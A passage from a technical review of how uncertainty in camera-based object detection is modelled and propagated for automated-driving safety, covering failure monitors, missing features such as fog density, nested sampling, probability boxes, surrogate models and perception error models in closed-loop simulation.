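A car can measure conditions that apply to the whole image, such as brightness, and may be able to obtain weather data, but it can't look up the distance and occlusion of a pedestrian its detector has missed.

In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) used eight such conditions, including weather, road type, time of day, contrast and blur, to predict when a large version of YOLOv5 would miss an object in BDD100K images. Their monitor groups similar conditions and attaches a readable rule to each group. They compared it with three standard types of classifier and with a monitor that raised alarms at random.

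| Monitor | Images in which it caught a miss | Images with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.2% | 23.6% |
| Naive Bayes | 18.5% | 20.8% |
| Decision tree | 19.3% | 20.6% |
| Neural network | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| Salvi and colleagues' monitor | 1.8% | 1.4% |

Salvi and colleagues conclude that naive Bayes and the decision tree were no better than random alarms at improving safety. Their own monitor raised few false alarms but caught few of the detector's misses, and about 40% of the images contained misses it didn't catch. It caught none in a second test, which counted only misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car.

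They attribute the small safety gain to the test conditions, because they had already excluded the two groups of conditions in which the detector seemed unreliable. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the 40% of images that still contained uncaught misses, which left plenty of room for improvement.

Ponn and colleagues' results suggest another explanation. Their forests had information about each object, and occlusion and class mattered much more than rain. A detector may find a nearby car and miss a half-hidden child in the same image, even though the weather and brightness are the same for both. The two studies used different detectors, data and targets, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it supports using object-level conditions mainly at design time, when a simulation or labels can supply them.

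### Fog density: the missing column

A forest can also predict poorly because its table lacks an important condition. Kurzidem, Burton and Schleiß (2023), in *AI for Safety*, looked for missing conditions by examining groups of similar cases separately. They used a random forest extended with boosting and studied its trees, its accuracy within each group, the distribution of the data and the correlations among the inputs.

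Kurzidem and colleagues considered three possible causes of poor predictions: the input features, the data and the model. An engineer might first check whether a poorly predicted group has too few rows. If it has enough, the engineer could try another type of model. If that doesn't help either, the most likely cause is a condition missing from the table. The researchers used this kind of elimination to identify fog density as the missing feature.

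They call fog density an "unknown unknown", a term from the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 21448. Here the term means an input that the meta-model lacked, whereas Miller and colleagues used it for object classes that never appeared in a detector's training images. Engineers already know that fog affects cameras, so they could readily suggest it as the missing feature. Elimination can indicate that something is missing, but someone still has to think of the right condition and record it.

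A missing feature can make reducible uncertainty look irreducible. Suppose clear air and fog are equally common, and a detector finds 90% of pedestrians in clear air and 50% in fog. If a found pedestrian counts as 1 and a missed one as 0, the variance of the outcome is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of detection.

| Information available to the meta-model | Chance of detection | Variance |
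|---|---|---|
| No information about fog | 0.70 | 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.21 |
| Clear air | 0.90 | 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 |
| Fog | 0.50 | 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25 |

With a fog column, the average variance is (0.09 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.17. The other 0.04 is the variance between the two detection rates, since each is 0.2 away from the average and 0.2<sup>2</sup> = 0.04. The variance formula is the same as for several models, with weather conditions in place of models.

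An engineer could remove the 0.04 by recording the fog, so it is epistemic under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's rule. Without the fog column, however, the full 0.21 looks aleatoric. A million more rows would only confirm the average of 0.70. Comparing several forests wouldn't reveal the problem either, because they would all predict about 0.70.

Some of the remaining 0.17 may still be reducible. Suppose half of the pedestrians in fog wear reflective jackets, and the detector finds 80% of them but only 20% of the others. Recording who wears a jacket would reduce the variance in fog from 0.25 to 0.16, and the average variance from 0.17 to 0.125.

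The missing 0.04 makes misses depend on one another, the danger that Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen warned of. If five pedestrians are at a crossing, a meta-model that omits fog and treats the misses as independent puts the chance of missing all five at 0.3<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.24%. Averaged over clear air and fog, the chance is about 1.6%, more than six times as high.

The average also depends on how often a place has fog. In a valley with fog 90% of the time, the detector would find 54% of pedestrians. In a dry region with fog 1% of the time, it would find almost 90%. A meta-model without a fog column would predict 70% in both places.

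In this example, the detector's uncertainty about a pedestrian hidden by fog may be aleatoric, while the engineer's uncertainty about how often the detector fails is partly epistemic until someone records the fog conditions.

In a simulation, engineers can set the fog density directly and so use the more precise detection rates. A moving car would have to measure the density, which Taylor and colleagues found difficult to do with a camera.

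## How is uncertainty carried through a model of the whole perception chain?

The perception chain consists of the components that turn a scene into a final list of objects, such as the lens, sensor, detector and tracker. Engineers can simulate the chain by replacing each component with a simpler model, called a surrogate, connecting the surrogates in order, and running many varied scenes through them. If each surrogate passes on a range of possible outputs instead of a single one, engineers can see how uncertain the final list is and what contributes most to that uncertainty.

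The calculation should separate what varies from scene to scene, such as pixel noise, from what the engineers don't know, such as the detector's true miss rate. Averaging over both gives a single risk figure that can look more certain than it is.

### Passing scenes from model to model

Kurzidem, Saad and Schleiß (2020) argued in *A Systematic Approach to Analyzing Perception Architectures in Autonomous Vehicles* that methods for validating autonomous systems rarely accounted for uncertainty. They proposed the following procedure.

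1. Represent the perception system as connected elements, each based on a model or meta-model of a technical component.
2. Describe the surroundings by parameters taken from a nearly motionless scene.
3. Vary the parameters. Each combination defines one input state.
4. Treat the input states as random variables inside the component models, to simulate aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.
5. Measure how much each model's output differs from its input, and use this dissimilarity as the measure of total uncertainty.
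6. Pass the result to the next component and repeat.

At the end of the chain, the altered input states show where the design falls short.

A simulation that passes whole scenes through both the camera and detector models can capture correlations between their errors. Measuring each component separately and adding the variances leaves these correlations out. Suppose the camera contributes a variance of 4 square pixels to the position of a box edge, and the detector contributes 9. If the two errors are unrelated, the total is 13. But if low light makes both worse, and their correlation is 0.5, the total is 4 + 9 + 2 × 0.5 × 2 × 3 = 19.

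*Analysis of Automotive Camera Sensor Noise Factors* applied two disturbances, an obstruction and windscreen distortion, to camera images, first separately and then together. The neural networks' loss of performance under both disturbances was not simply the sum of the separate losses, so tests that vary one disturbance at a time can be misleading.

Dissimilarity is a broad measure of uncertainty because it includes systematic errors as well as random ones. If a camera model always places objects 2 metres too far away, its output differs from its input, even though an engineer who knew about the shift could subtract it. The measure also gives only a total, so it doesn't show how much of the difference more data could remove. As with the missing fog column, the input states cover only what the chosen parameters can describe.

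Kurzidem, Burton and Schleiß (2023), in *SafeSens*, use meta-models to build whole perception architectures and quantify the uncertainty within them. They favour simulation because it can process many inputs quickly and include dangerous situations safely. Each meta-model includes aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, depending on the kind of component it approximates. They demonstrate the approach on camera-based object detection.

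### A camera model connected to random forests

Misik's master's thesis, *Simulative Uncertainty Analysis of Camera-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, joins two models. The first represents the surroundings and the camera, and gives the uncertainty in an object's measurement. The second consists of random forests trained to imitate the detector YOLO, and gives the uncertainty about the object's existence, location and size. Misik ran many sampled inputs through both models to find how much the outputs varied and which inputs caused the variation.

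The measurement of an object was more uncertain than the belief in its existence. Misik attributes this partly to YOLO's robustness, since disturbances that spoil the measurement may not stop YOLO from recognising the object. Measurement uncertainty was highly sensitive to random noise in the image, while uncertainty about existence, location and size was highly sensitive to distance. If the same holds for a real car, a less noisy sensor would improve measurements but might do little to reduce uncertainty about distant pedestrians.

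One common measure of sensitivity is the first-order Sobol index:

*S*<sub>i</sub> = Var(average output for each value of input *i*) / Var(output)

In the earlier fog example, fog accounted for 0.04 of the total variance of 0.21, so its index is 0.19. In the valley with fog 90% of the time, fog is just as harmful to the detector, but the index falls to 0.06 because the fog hardly varies. A sensitivity to distance likewise depends on the range of distances simulated, so a study confined to nearby pedestrians could rank distance much lower.

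The results also depend on how well the forests reproduce the detector's behaviour. Misik judged that their errors were low enough for them to do this accurately for YOLO, but the forests that Kurzidem and colleagues later trained on YOLOv5 were unreliable for large box shifts. The sensitivities are therefore more reliable for the detector's ordinary errors than for its large ones.

### Two loops instead of one

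Suppose tests leave three values for a detector's miss rate equally plausible: 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06. If a simulation draws one of these at random for each pedestrian, its miss rate over many pedestrians will be about 0.03. That figure doesn't show that the true rate could be twice as high.

Nested sampling keeps the range visible by using two loops.

1. The outer loop draws a value for everything that is fixed but unknown, such as a miss rate of 0.06.
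2. The inner loop keeps that value and simulates, say, 10,000 encounters, drawing afresh whatever varies between them, such as the pedestrian's position and the pixel noise.
3. The program records the share of pedestrians missed, then returns to the outer loop for another value.

The output is now three results, close to 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06. If the car's design allows a miss rate of at most 0.04, the single figure of 0.03 meets the requirement, but the nested version shows a one-in-three chance that the detector fails it. Simulating more encounters won't reduce that chance, but testing the real detector on more pedestrians could show whether it meets the requirement.

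Averaging too early can also understate the risk itself, as it did for the five pedestrians in fog. If two detectors share the unknown miss rate above but otherwise fail independently, the chance that both miss a pedestrian averages 0.00137, while squaring the average miss rate of 0.03 gives only 0.0009.

Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the methods behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams. They treat uncertainty about whether a sensor will miss a given pedestrian as aleatoric, and uncertainty about the sensor's miss rate as epistemic. In one example, the car brakes if at least two of its three sensors (camera, radar and laser scanner) detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, one sensor never missed the pedestrian, one missed once and one missed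 twice.

A sensor with no misses in 1,000 tests may still have a failure rate above zero. Werling and colleagues therefore start by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, then update this with the test results. For *k* misses in *n* tests, the average plausible rate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so the three rates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two of them fail is

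*p* = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> + *p*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub> − 2*p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub>*p*<sub>3</sub>

This comes to 1.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, or about 1 in 91,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the braking system as a whole would require about 100,000 stops without a failure. Modelling the chain therefore cuts the test data needed by a factor of about 100, but only if the assumption of independence holds.

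Werling and colleagues write that separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty is helpful but "not crucial", because probability theory can combine both into one estimate of risk. They are right about the average risk, as long as the calculation accounts for unknowns that several components share. But the single estimate doesn't show how uncertain the risk is. Given their plausible failure rates, the standard deviation of *p* is about 1.0 × 10<sup>−5</sup>, nearly as large as *p* itself, which a regulator might want to know before accepting the estimate of 1 in 91,000.

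The more dangerous assumption is that sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues point out that radar and laser scanners can both struggle to distinguish a stationary object from the background. When engineers can identify such a common cause, they should split the test data by that cause and estimate a separate failure rate for each subset.

In another of BMW's examples, 100,000 simulated encounters gave a risk of 5.6 × 10<sup>−5</sup> for an injury of a given severity, plus or minus 1.1 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. This margin of error reflects only the number of simulated encounters. Simulating a hundred times as many would shrink it to a tenth but would reveal nothing more about the sensors.

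### Probability boxes

When engineers have no grounds for calling three miss rates equally likely, they can use a probability box, or p-box, to work with ranges alone. A p-box is a lower and an upper bound on a cumulative distribution, which gives, for every value of *x*, the chance that a quantity is at most *x*.

Suppose the error in a box edge follows a bell curve, but the engineers know only that its mean is between 0 and 2 pixels and its standard deviation between 3 and 5. The chance of an error above 10 pixels then ranges from 0.04% (mean 0, standard deviation 3) to 5.5% (mean 2, standard deviation 5). Repeating the calculation for every error threshold gives two curves, one for the lowest chance and one for the highest. The gap between them represents epistemic uncertainty, and their gradual slope represents aleatoric uncertainty.

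Nested sampling can produce these bounds too. *Structural reliability analysis for p-boxes using multi-level meta-models* (2017) describes an algorithm that computes a failure probability for each possible set of parameters, then takes the smallest and largest results. For the three miss rates above, the algorithm would give a range from 0.01 to 0.06 and no average.

The number of simulations grows quickly, since 200 outer draws with 10,000 encounters each require two million. *Uncertainty propagation of p-boxes using sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2016) therefore uses surrogate models at two levels of the calculation. In the 2017 paper's version, one surrogate replaces the original model, and two more replace the functions that give the lower and upper bounds.

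*Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation* (2025) needed only 200 runs of the full model to estimate the bounds for a crash box, a car part that absorbs energy in a collision. Five of the model's inputs were random variables, and two, the mass and speed of the object that hits the crash box, were ranges. The paper treats the uncertainty in those two as mainly epistemic. Both vary from one collision to the next, so another engineer could reasonably have called it aleatoric.

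Expressing probabilities as ranges can protect against false precision in a model of the perception chain. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) used ranges for the detection probabilities of a YOLOv11 network at each distance. The resulting range for the safety of a simulated braking system always contained the measured value, while the result from a version without the ranges never did. A range from 0 to 1 would also always contain the true value, so a useful range must be narrow enough to support a decision.

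### GAS: replacing the simulation with a polynomial

Even a single loop can be slow if the simulator has to render an image at every step. *GAS* (Joshi, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) replaces a whole vehicle model, including perception, control and movement, with a polynomial. Its main example is a farm robot that drives between two rows of crops. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the robot's heading and its distance from the centre line. The network is not an object detector because it outputs these two numbers rather than boxes, but the method of passing on a detector's errors would be similar.

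In the full simulation, 1,000 robots each take 100 steps of 0.1 seconds. Creating and processing the images takes more than 99% of the running time. GAS avoids most of this work in three stages.

1. Choose an 11 × 11 grid of headings and distances. At each point, create 350 images with random crops, growth stages and lighting, and record the network's estimates.
2. Fit a polynomial that predicts the mean and covariance of these estimates for any heading and distance. This is the perception model.
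3. Connect the perception model to the robot's steering and movement, and fit another polynomial to the whole system.

The final polynomial predicts where the robot will be one step later. It has 70 terms and four inputs: the heading, the distance and two random numbers that represent the perception error.

The third stage uses generalised polynomial chaos, which builds the approximation from a set of standard polynomials Ψ<sub>i</sub>:

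*f*(*x*) ≈ Σ<sub>i</sub> *c*<sub>i</sub> Ψ<sub>i</sub>(*x*), where *c*<sub>i</sub> = E[*f*(*x*) Ψ<sub>i</sub>(*x*)] / E[Ψ<sub>i</sub>(*x*)<sup>2</sup>]

E means the average over the random inputs. The polynomials are orthogonal (the average product of any two different ones is zero), so each term adds its own share of the variance, which makes sensitivities easy to calculate. Suppose an error equals 3*x*<sub>1</sub> + 2*x*<sub>2</sub> + (*x*<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> − 1), where *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The three terms contribute variances of 9, 4 and 2. The Sobol index of *x*<sub>1</sub> is (9 + 2)/15, or 0.73, and that of *x*<sub>2</sub> is 4/15, or 0.27.

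Joshi and colleagues tested GAS on the robot, two self-driving cart scenarios and two aircraft scenarios.

| Scenario | Full simulation | GAS | Speed-up | Steps with no significant difference in safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm robot | 19.5 hours | 8.5 hours | 2.3 times | 99 of 100 |
| Cart, straight path | 6.8 hours | 3.3 hours | 2.1 times | 97 of 100 |
| Cart, curved path | 6.5 hours | 3.1 hours | 2.1 times | 98 of 100 |
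| Aircraft, lookup table | 8.0 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 7.3 times | 100 of 100 |
| Aircraft, neural network | 10.7 seconds | 1.2 seconds | 8.9 times | 100 of 100 |

The paper reports an average speed-up of 3.7 times, but the two aircraft scenarios, which have no camera, raise that average. In the camera scenarios, the speed-up is close to the reduction in the number of images needed, from up to 100,000 for the full simulation to 121 × 350 = 42,350 for the perception model.

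Reusing the perception model saves much more time. If developers change only the steering software, they can fit a new polynomial in seconds. Testing ten versions of the steering software would take about 195 hours with the full simulation and 8.5 hours with GAS.

The last column of the table shows that a statistical test found no difference, which is weaker than showing that the results are equal. But the errors in the estimated probability of staying safe were small, at 0.001 to 0.007. Other outputs were less accurate. At the end of the straight path, the carts' average distance from the centre line was 16 centimetres with GAS and 8 centimetres in the full simulation. This hardly affected the safety estimate because the carts were allowed to stray up to 1.2 metres.

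Joshi and colleagues also report close agreement on sensitivities, with an average speed-up of 1.4 times. However, their baseline for sensitivities contained the same perception model, so the comparison tests the final polynomial but not whether the perception model represents the neural network correctly.

GAS combines the effects of crops, lighting and network errors into one random error, and draws a new value every 0.1 seconds. On a real run, the crop and the light would stay much the same for minutes, so part of the error would persist instead of averaging out. A nested simulation could draw those conditions once per run and redraw only the remaining noise at each step.

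GAS also has no outer loop for uncertainty about the perception model itself. When Joshi and colleagues used 100 images per grid point instead of 350, the largest gap between the robot's simulated distributions and the true ones rose from 0.14 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. They could see this by comparing with the full simulation, which a developer who had only the surrogate could not do. *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021), which replaces an object detector with a small neural network, acknowledges the same limitation and does not explore the surrogate's own uncertainty.

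### Does each component have its own kind of uncertainty?

*SafeSens* assigns aleatoric uncertainty to sensors and epistemic uncertainty to learned detectors. This is a reasonable starting point if it means that random noise dominates in a sensor and limited training dominates in a learned detector, but taken strictly, it leaves out part of the uncertainty in both. A learned detector also receives noisy and ambiguous images, and a camera model can be wrong about the real camera. For example, the model may assume the noise level measured in daylight when the sensor is three times noisier at night. This uncertainty is epistemic because a few night-time measurements would correct the mistake.

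Serban, Poll and Visser, in *Towards Using Probabilistic Models to Design Software Systems with Inherent Uncertainty*, estimate both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty for every learned component. They pass both through a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked variables in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables feeding into it. They use dropout to estimate epistemic uncertainty, and the final layer of each component's neural network to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, which they call stochastic. They then classify each estimate as high or low.

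In the design with separate networks for each task, the object detector has high epistemic uncertainty in 14% of cases and high stochastic uncertainty in 16%. Its output is highly uncertain in 41% of cases if only the epistemic part is high, 57% if only the stochastic part is high, and always if both are. Overall, the output is therefore highly uncertain in about 15% of cases. Counting only epistemic uncertainty would reduce this to 0.14 × 0.41, or about 6%, giving the planner far too low an estimate. These figures come from dropout and output scores, which may not separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly, but leaving out either kind would still lower the total.

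In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023) classify uncertainty as aleatory or epistemic according to the chosen model rather than the component. In their example, the positions of two planets have aleatory uncertainty in a model built from repeated observations, but none in a model based on Newton's laws.

Gansch and Adee apply this to a camera and classifier that must recognise cars and pedestrians. Uncertainty about whether the next object is a car (60%), a pedestrian (30%) or something unknown (10%) is aleatory. Their doubt about how well the classifier performs is epistemic, and they express it by leaving some probability undecided between outputs. For a real car, they assign 0.9 to the output "car" and 0.05 to "car or pedestrian", so the chance of a correct output is between 0.90 and 0.95. They use the term "ontological uncertainty" for the possibility that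 objects exist that are missing from the model. More tests with cars and pedestrians would narrow the range for known objects, but finding the missing ones requires a broader study of the roads.

For a simulation, it therefore makes more sense to label each uncertain quantity than each component. The examples below show how a single part of the model can contribute to both loops.

| Part of the model | Inner loop: varies between encounters | Outer loop: fixed but unknown |
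|---|---|---|
| Scene | Whether there is fog | How often this road has fog |
| Camera | Noise in each pixel | The sensor's noise level at night |
| Detector | Whether it finds this half-hidden pedestrian | Its miss rate for half-hidden pedestrians |
| Surrogate for the detector | Scatter around its predicted box position | Whether its predictions hold outside its training table |

These labels can differ from those that a detector's own uncertainty estimates suggest. Suppose engineers test a finished detector on 10,000 representative images of motorised tricycles and find that it misses 40% of them. An ensemble might still show high epistemic uncertainty about each tricycle, because more training could improve the detector. But the engineers know this detector's miss rate to within about one percentage point, so their simulation can draw each miss at random in the inner loop. If the developers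 retrain the detector, its miss rate returns to the outer loop until someone tests it again.

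## What do driving simulations with modelled camera errors show?

A detector's miss rate doesn't show how often a car will crash. A car can miss a pedestrian in one video frame, detect them in the next and still stop in time. It can also detect a pedestrian in every frame but place them two metres to the side, and drive into them. To find out which errors matter, engineers use closed-loop simulation, in which the car's software reacts to an imperfect list of objects and each reaction changes what the car meets next.

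In one driving simulation, replacing perfect perception with a real detector more than doubled collisions. In another, long-lasting errors were more dangerous than brief ones. These results depend on models of perception errors that researchers have hardly begun to check against real cars.

### Perfect lists and rendered images

Many simulators skip the camera and the detector, and give the planner (the software that chooses the car's path and speed) a perfect list of objects. *Patronus* (2026) describes a driving system tested this way. Its planner received exact positions, speeds and sizes, with no misses, false detections or delays. The list included pedestrians hidden behind parked trucks, because the simulator filtered objects only by distance. *Patronus* treats the resulting scores as an upper bound on what the planner could achieve with real sensors.

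Other simulators remove objects that are hidden or outside the camera's view. Fei, Johansson and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Causal Probabilistic Framework for Perception-Informed Closed-Loop Simulation of Autonomous Driving* that the data on the remaining objects still contain no errors, even in thick fog.

An alternative to modelling camera errors is to render camera images and run the real detector on them. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues did this in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), testing several recent detectors on a stop sign in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Fog and low sun harmed detection most. The researchers checked these findings against recordings from a real test car, but only qualitatively. Rendering needs so much graphics hardware that Fei and colleagues consider it unsuitable for the very large numbers of runs that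 regulators and safety-rating bodies increasingly expect.

Rendered images may also differ from real ones in ways that affect a detector's output. *Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) tests planners on images from a generative world model, a neural network that produces the camera view as the car moves. When the simulated car followed the recorded path of a human driver, it completed all 90 test events, so the simulation itself did not cause failures. This check does not show whether perception software makes the same mistakes on generated images as on real ones.

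Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, compared real driving images with synthetic copies from ten image generators. For each image, they searched for a small change that would shift a perception model's output by a set amount. The changed pixels indicate which parts of the image the output depended on. Close agreement between the outputs on a real image and its copy was, at best, a weak sign that the model had relied on the same parts of both. A model can therefore produce matching outputs for different reasons, and the outputs may differ in another scene. They tested three models that steer the car or mark out the road and its lanes, so the result may not apply to object detectors.

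### From true objects to perceived ones

A perception error model avoids images altogether. It is a surrogate that takes the true objects in a simulated scene and returns them with realistic errors. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, write this as

PEM(*W*) ≈ *W* + *E*

where *W* is the true list of objects and *E* is the error that the sensors and perception software would introduce. A typical model works as follows.

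1. Look up each object's distance, direction and visibility.
2. Decide at random whether the detector finds it, using the detection probability for those conditions.
3. If it does, draw an error in the object's position, and in some models its size.
4. Give the altered list to the planner, move the car, and repeat.

For example, the model might give a half-hidden pedestrian 30 metres away a 70% chance of detection. If the random draw results in a detection and the distance error is +5%, the planner receives a report of a pedestrian 31.5 metres away.

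Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, argue that a simulation may not need photorealistic images if its surrogate detector is accurate in the same situations as the real one. This condition is hard to meet because the surrogate must receive every feature of the situation that affects the real detector.

### Fitting the errors to data

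Piazzoni and colleagues fitted their model to the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system. They ran the software on 1,000 recorded scenes from nuScenes and compared its output with the labelled objects. They divided the car's surroundings into cells 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide, with four levels of visibility for each. For each combination of cell and visibility level, the model has two numbers for detection and five for the average, spread and correlation of the position errors. Where a cell had little data, they also drew on neighbouring cells.

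Piazzoni and colleagues fitted one model for a front camera, one for a laser scanner, and one for camera, laser and radar together. Apollo then drove through each of three simulated scenarios 500 times with each model. The table shows how often the car came within a metre of the pedestrian or the other car, which they consider as severe as a collision.

| Scenario | Front camera | Laser scanner | All sensors |
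|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps into the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slower car ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

With the camera model, Apollo detected the pedestrian about as often as with the other models, but large position errors kept it from recognising the coming collision. An engineer who compared only detection rates would have overlooked the problem. The scenario with two hazards was safer than the one with only the pedestrian because the car ahead made Apollo drive more slowly. The results concern one front camera and one perception system, so they don't show that cameras are unsafe in general.

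*A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, by Sadeghi and colleagues at the driving-software company Five AI, replaces the grid of cells with a small neural network. The network takes inputs including an object's position, speed, size and visibility, and returns a detection probability and a bell curve for the position. It imitates laser-based detectors, not camera-based ones, but the study is a useful test of the method because the real detector could also be used to drive the same simulated car.

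In the first task, the car ahead changes lane and reveals a parked car. Sadeghi and colleagues compared four substitutes for the detector. The last column gives the average distance between the car's position with each substitute and its position with the real detector, as a share of the same distance for the perfect list.

| Source of the object list | Hardest braking, share of maximum | Deviation from the real detector's run |
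|---|---|---|
| Real detector | 100% | 0% |
| Neural surrogate | 100% | 8% |
| Misses only, exact positions | 52% | 32% |
| Position and speed noise only, no misses | 38% | 98% |
| Perfect list | 9% | 100% |

Missed detections caused the late braking, so adding noise to a perfect object list, the simplest way to make a simulation look realistic, was almost useless here. The neural surrogate cut the computing time per frame from 1.64 to 0.09 seconds on a laptop processor.

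In a much larger set of town and motorway drives, the car hit other vehicles 60 times with the real detector, 63 times with the surrogate and 23 times with a perfect list. The detector and surrogate results agreed less closely on other measures. The median time between collisions was 41 seconds with the detector and 63 with the surrogate, and the car completed 82% of its route with the detector but 94% with the surrogate.

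Sadeghi and colleagues attribute the difference in route completion to false detections. The real detector sometimes misidentified street furniture as an obstacle, which disrupted the planner. Their surrogate can't produce such false detections because it only alters objects that exist. The models by Piazzoni and colleagues and by Innes and Ramamoorthy have the same limitation.

False detections can matter more than missed objects. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) compared how one planner responded to the objects that a low-compute and a higher-compute detector would report in 1,440 recorded traffic situations. The choice of detector changed the planner's safety score in 45 situations, but in only 6 after the researchers deleted detections that matched no real object.

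### Rare crashes and repeated misses

A good detector rarely causes a crash, so a simulation may need an impractical number of runs to produce one. Innes and Ramamoorthy simulated a car that follows 15 metres behind another at 70 km/h and must brake when the front car stops abruptly. They trained an error model to imitate YOLOv3, using the detector's results on 37,498 labelled objects in KITTI. In 10,000 ordinary runs, the car never crashed.

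They therefore used importance sampling, which makes misses more common and then corrects for the change:

crash probability ≈ (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *c*<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>/*q*<sub>i</sub>

Here *N* is the number of runs, and *c*<sub>i</sub> is 1 if run *i* ended in a crash and 0 otherwise. The sequence of detections and misses in run *i* has probability *p*<sub>i</sub> under the original error model and *q*<sub>i</sub> under the altered one. Suppose a crash requires five misses in a row, and the chance of each is 2%. About one run in 300 million would crash. If the engineer raises the chance of each miss to 50%, one run in 32 crashes, and each crash counts as (0.02/0.5)<sup>5</sup>, or about a ten-millionth of a crash.

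The chance of a miss has to be raised selectively. When Innes and Ramamoorthy set it to 50% throughout, 77 of 100 runs crashed, but most contained so many needless misses that they were extremely improbable. The estimated crash probability was about 18,000 times higher with 1,000 runs than with 100. Their own method learned, over ten rounds of 100 runs, to raise the chance of a miss mainly when the cars were dangerously close. In the final round, 52 of 100 runs crashed, and the estimated crash probability was 5 × 10<sup>−15</sup>, with a standard error of 4 × 10<sup>−15</sup>.

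That is one crash in 200 trillion encounters, and a real car is unlikely to be that safe. The figure is correct only if the error model is correct. The model draws each frame's result independently, given the distance and a few other conditions, so it understates the risk from any cause of misses that persists across frames, such as a type of vehicle that the detector never recognises.

Piazzoni and colleagues allow for some persistence by using one detection probability after a detection and another after a miss. If a detector misses an object in 10% of frames overall, but a miss follows a miss 80% of the time, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.1 × 0.8<sup>9</sup>, or 1.3%. With independent frames it would be one in ten billion. However, their model uses only the result of the previous step, so it can't represent a tricycle that the detector will miss throughout the encounter.

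Position errors can persist too. *Mind the Noise* (2026), a study of software that predicts the movements of other road users, adds new random position noise at every time step, with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres for an object 50 metres away. A tracker that averaged 25 such measurements would reduce the error to 1 centimetre, but averaging would not reduce a constant 5-centimetre error from a badly aligned camera. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) therefore includes a limited constant error alongside noise and random jumps.

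Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, directly tested the effect of error persistence in 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights. They injected six types of error, including missed cars, phantom cars and delays, with probabilities from 1% to 50%. In some runs, the simulator drew at random whether an error occurred in each cycle of about 15 milliseconds. In others, it drew only once, and any error lasted for the whole run. For a given probability, errors were therefore present for the same share of the time on average in both kinds of run. Compared with runs without injected errors, the odds of a collision were 2.3 times as high with intermittent errors and 3.9 times as high with permanent ones.

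Missed cars multiplied the odds of a crash by 5.2, and phantom cars multiplied them by 2.2. But when the simulator hid or invented the third car in the line of traffic, the odds fell to about a quarter of normal, probably because of the timing in this one scenario. The researchers chose the types and frequencies of error by hand, so the figures show how sensitive a simple planner is to these errors, not how often a real car would crash.

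### Modelling the causes of camera errors

Fei and colleagues, who work at Volvo Cars, the Dutch research organisation TNO, the driving-software company Zenseact and two universities, start from the physical causes of errors. They built a Bayesian network in which each variable has the form

*X*<sub>i</sub> = *g*<sub>i</sub>(causes of *X*<sub>i</sub>) + ε<sub>i</sub>

The function *g*<sub>i</sub> is a physical or empirical relation, such as the effect of light on contrast, and ε<sub>i</sub> is random noise. The team derived the links from technical specifications and from a systematic list of ways the camera system can fail. The network contains three chains of causes.

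The model starts with the contrast between an object and its background, which is low for a black car in front of a black wall. Fog reduces this contrast more the farther away the object is, and raindrops, spray and scratches on the lens reduce it further. In poor light, the sensor also adds noise. The model then compares two quantities with thresholds taken from experiments and rules of thumb in the literature.

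| Quantity | Detection usually fails | Detection usually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised contrast | Below 10 | Above 30 |
| Contrast-to-noise ratio | Below 3 | Above 6 |

Fog, hot air above the road and drops on the lens blur an object's edges, so the object can look larger or smaller than it is. This also causes errors in its estimated distance. For example, if a car 60 metres away appears 30 pixels wide and blur widens it to 33, software that estimates distance from width will place it at about 55 metres.

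The model merges two vehicles when one partly covers the other in the image and the IoU of their bounding boxes exceeds the threshold for non-maximum suppression. It removes one vehicle from the list and changes the size and position of the other.

At each time step, the simulator passes the weather, light and true objects to the network, which computes the probability of each failure. The software draws failures at random and alters the object list before the driver-assistance system receives it. Fei and colleagues tested this in three scenarios and compared how the car behaved with how it behaved under perfect sensing.

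| Scenario | Injected errors | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead in darkness | Brief misses | Almost identical braking |
| Moving car ahead in fog and rain | Brief misses, unsteady size and distance | Almost identical speed, but rough acceleration |
| Car ahead leaves the lane, with another car beyond it | Two cars merged into a wide object that seems closer | Sudden, unneeded braking |

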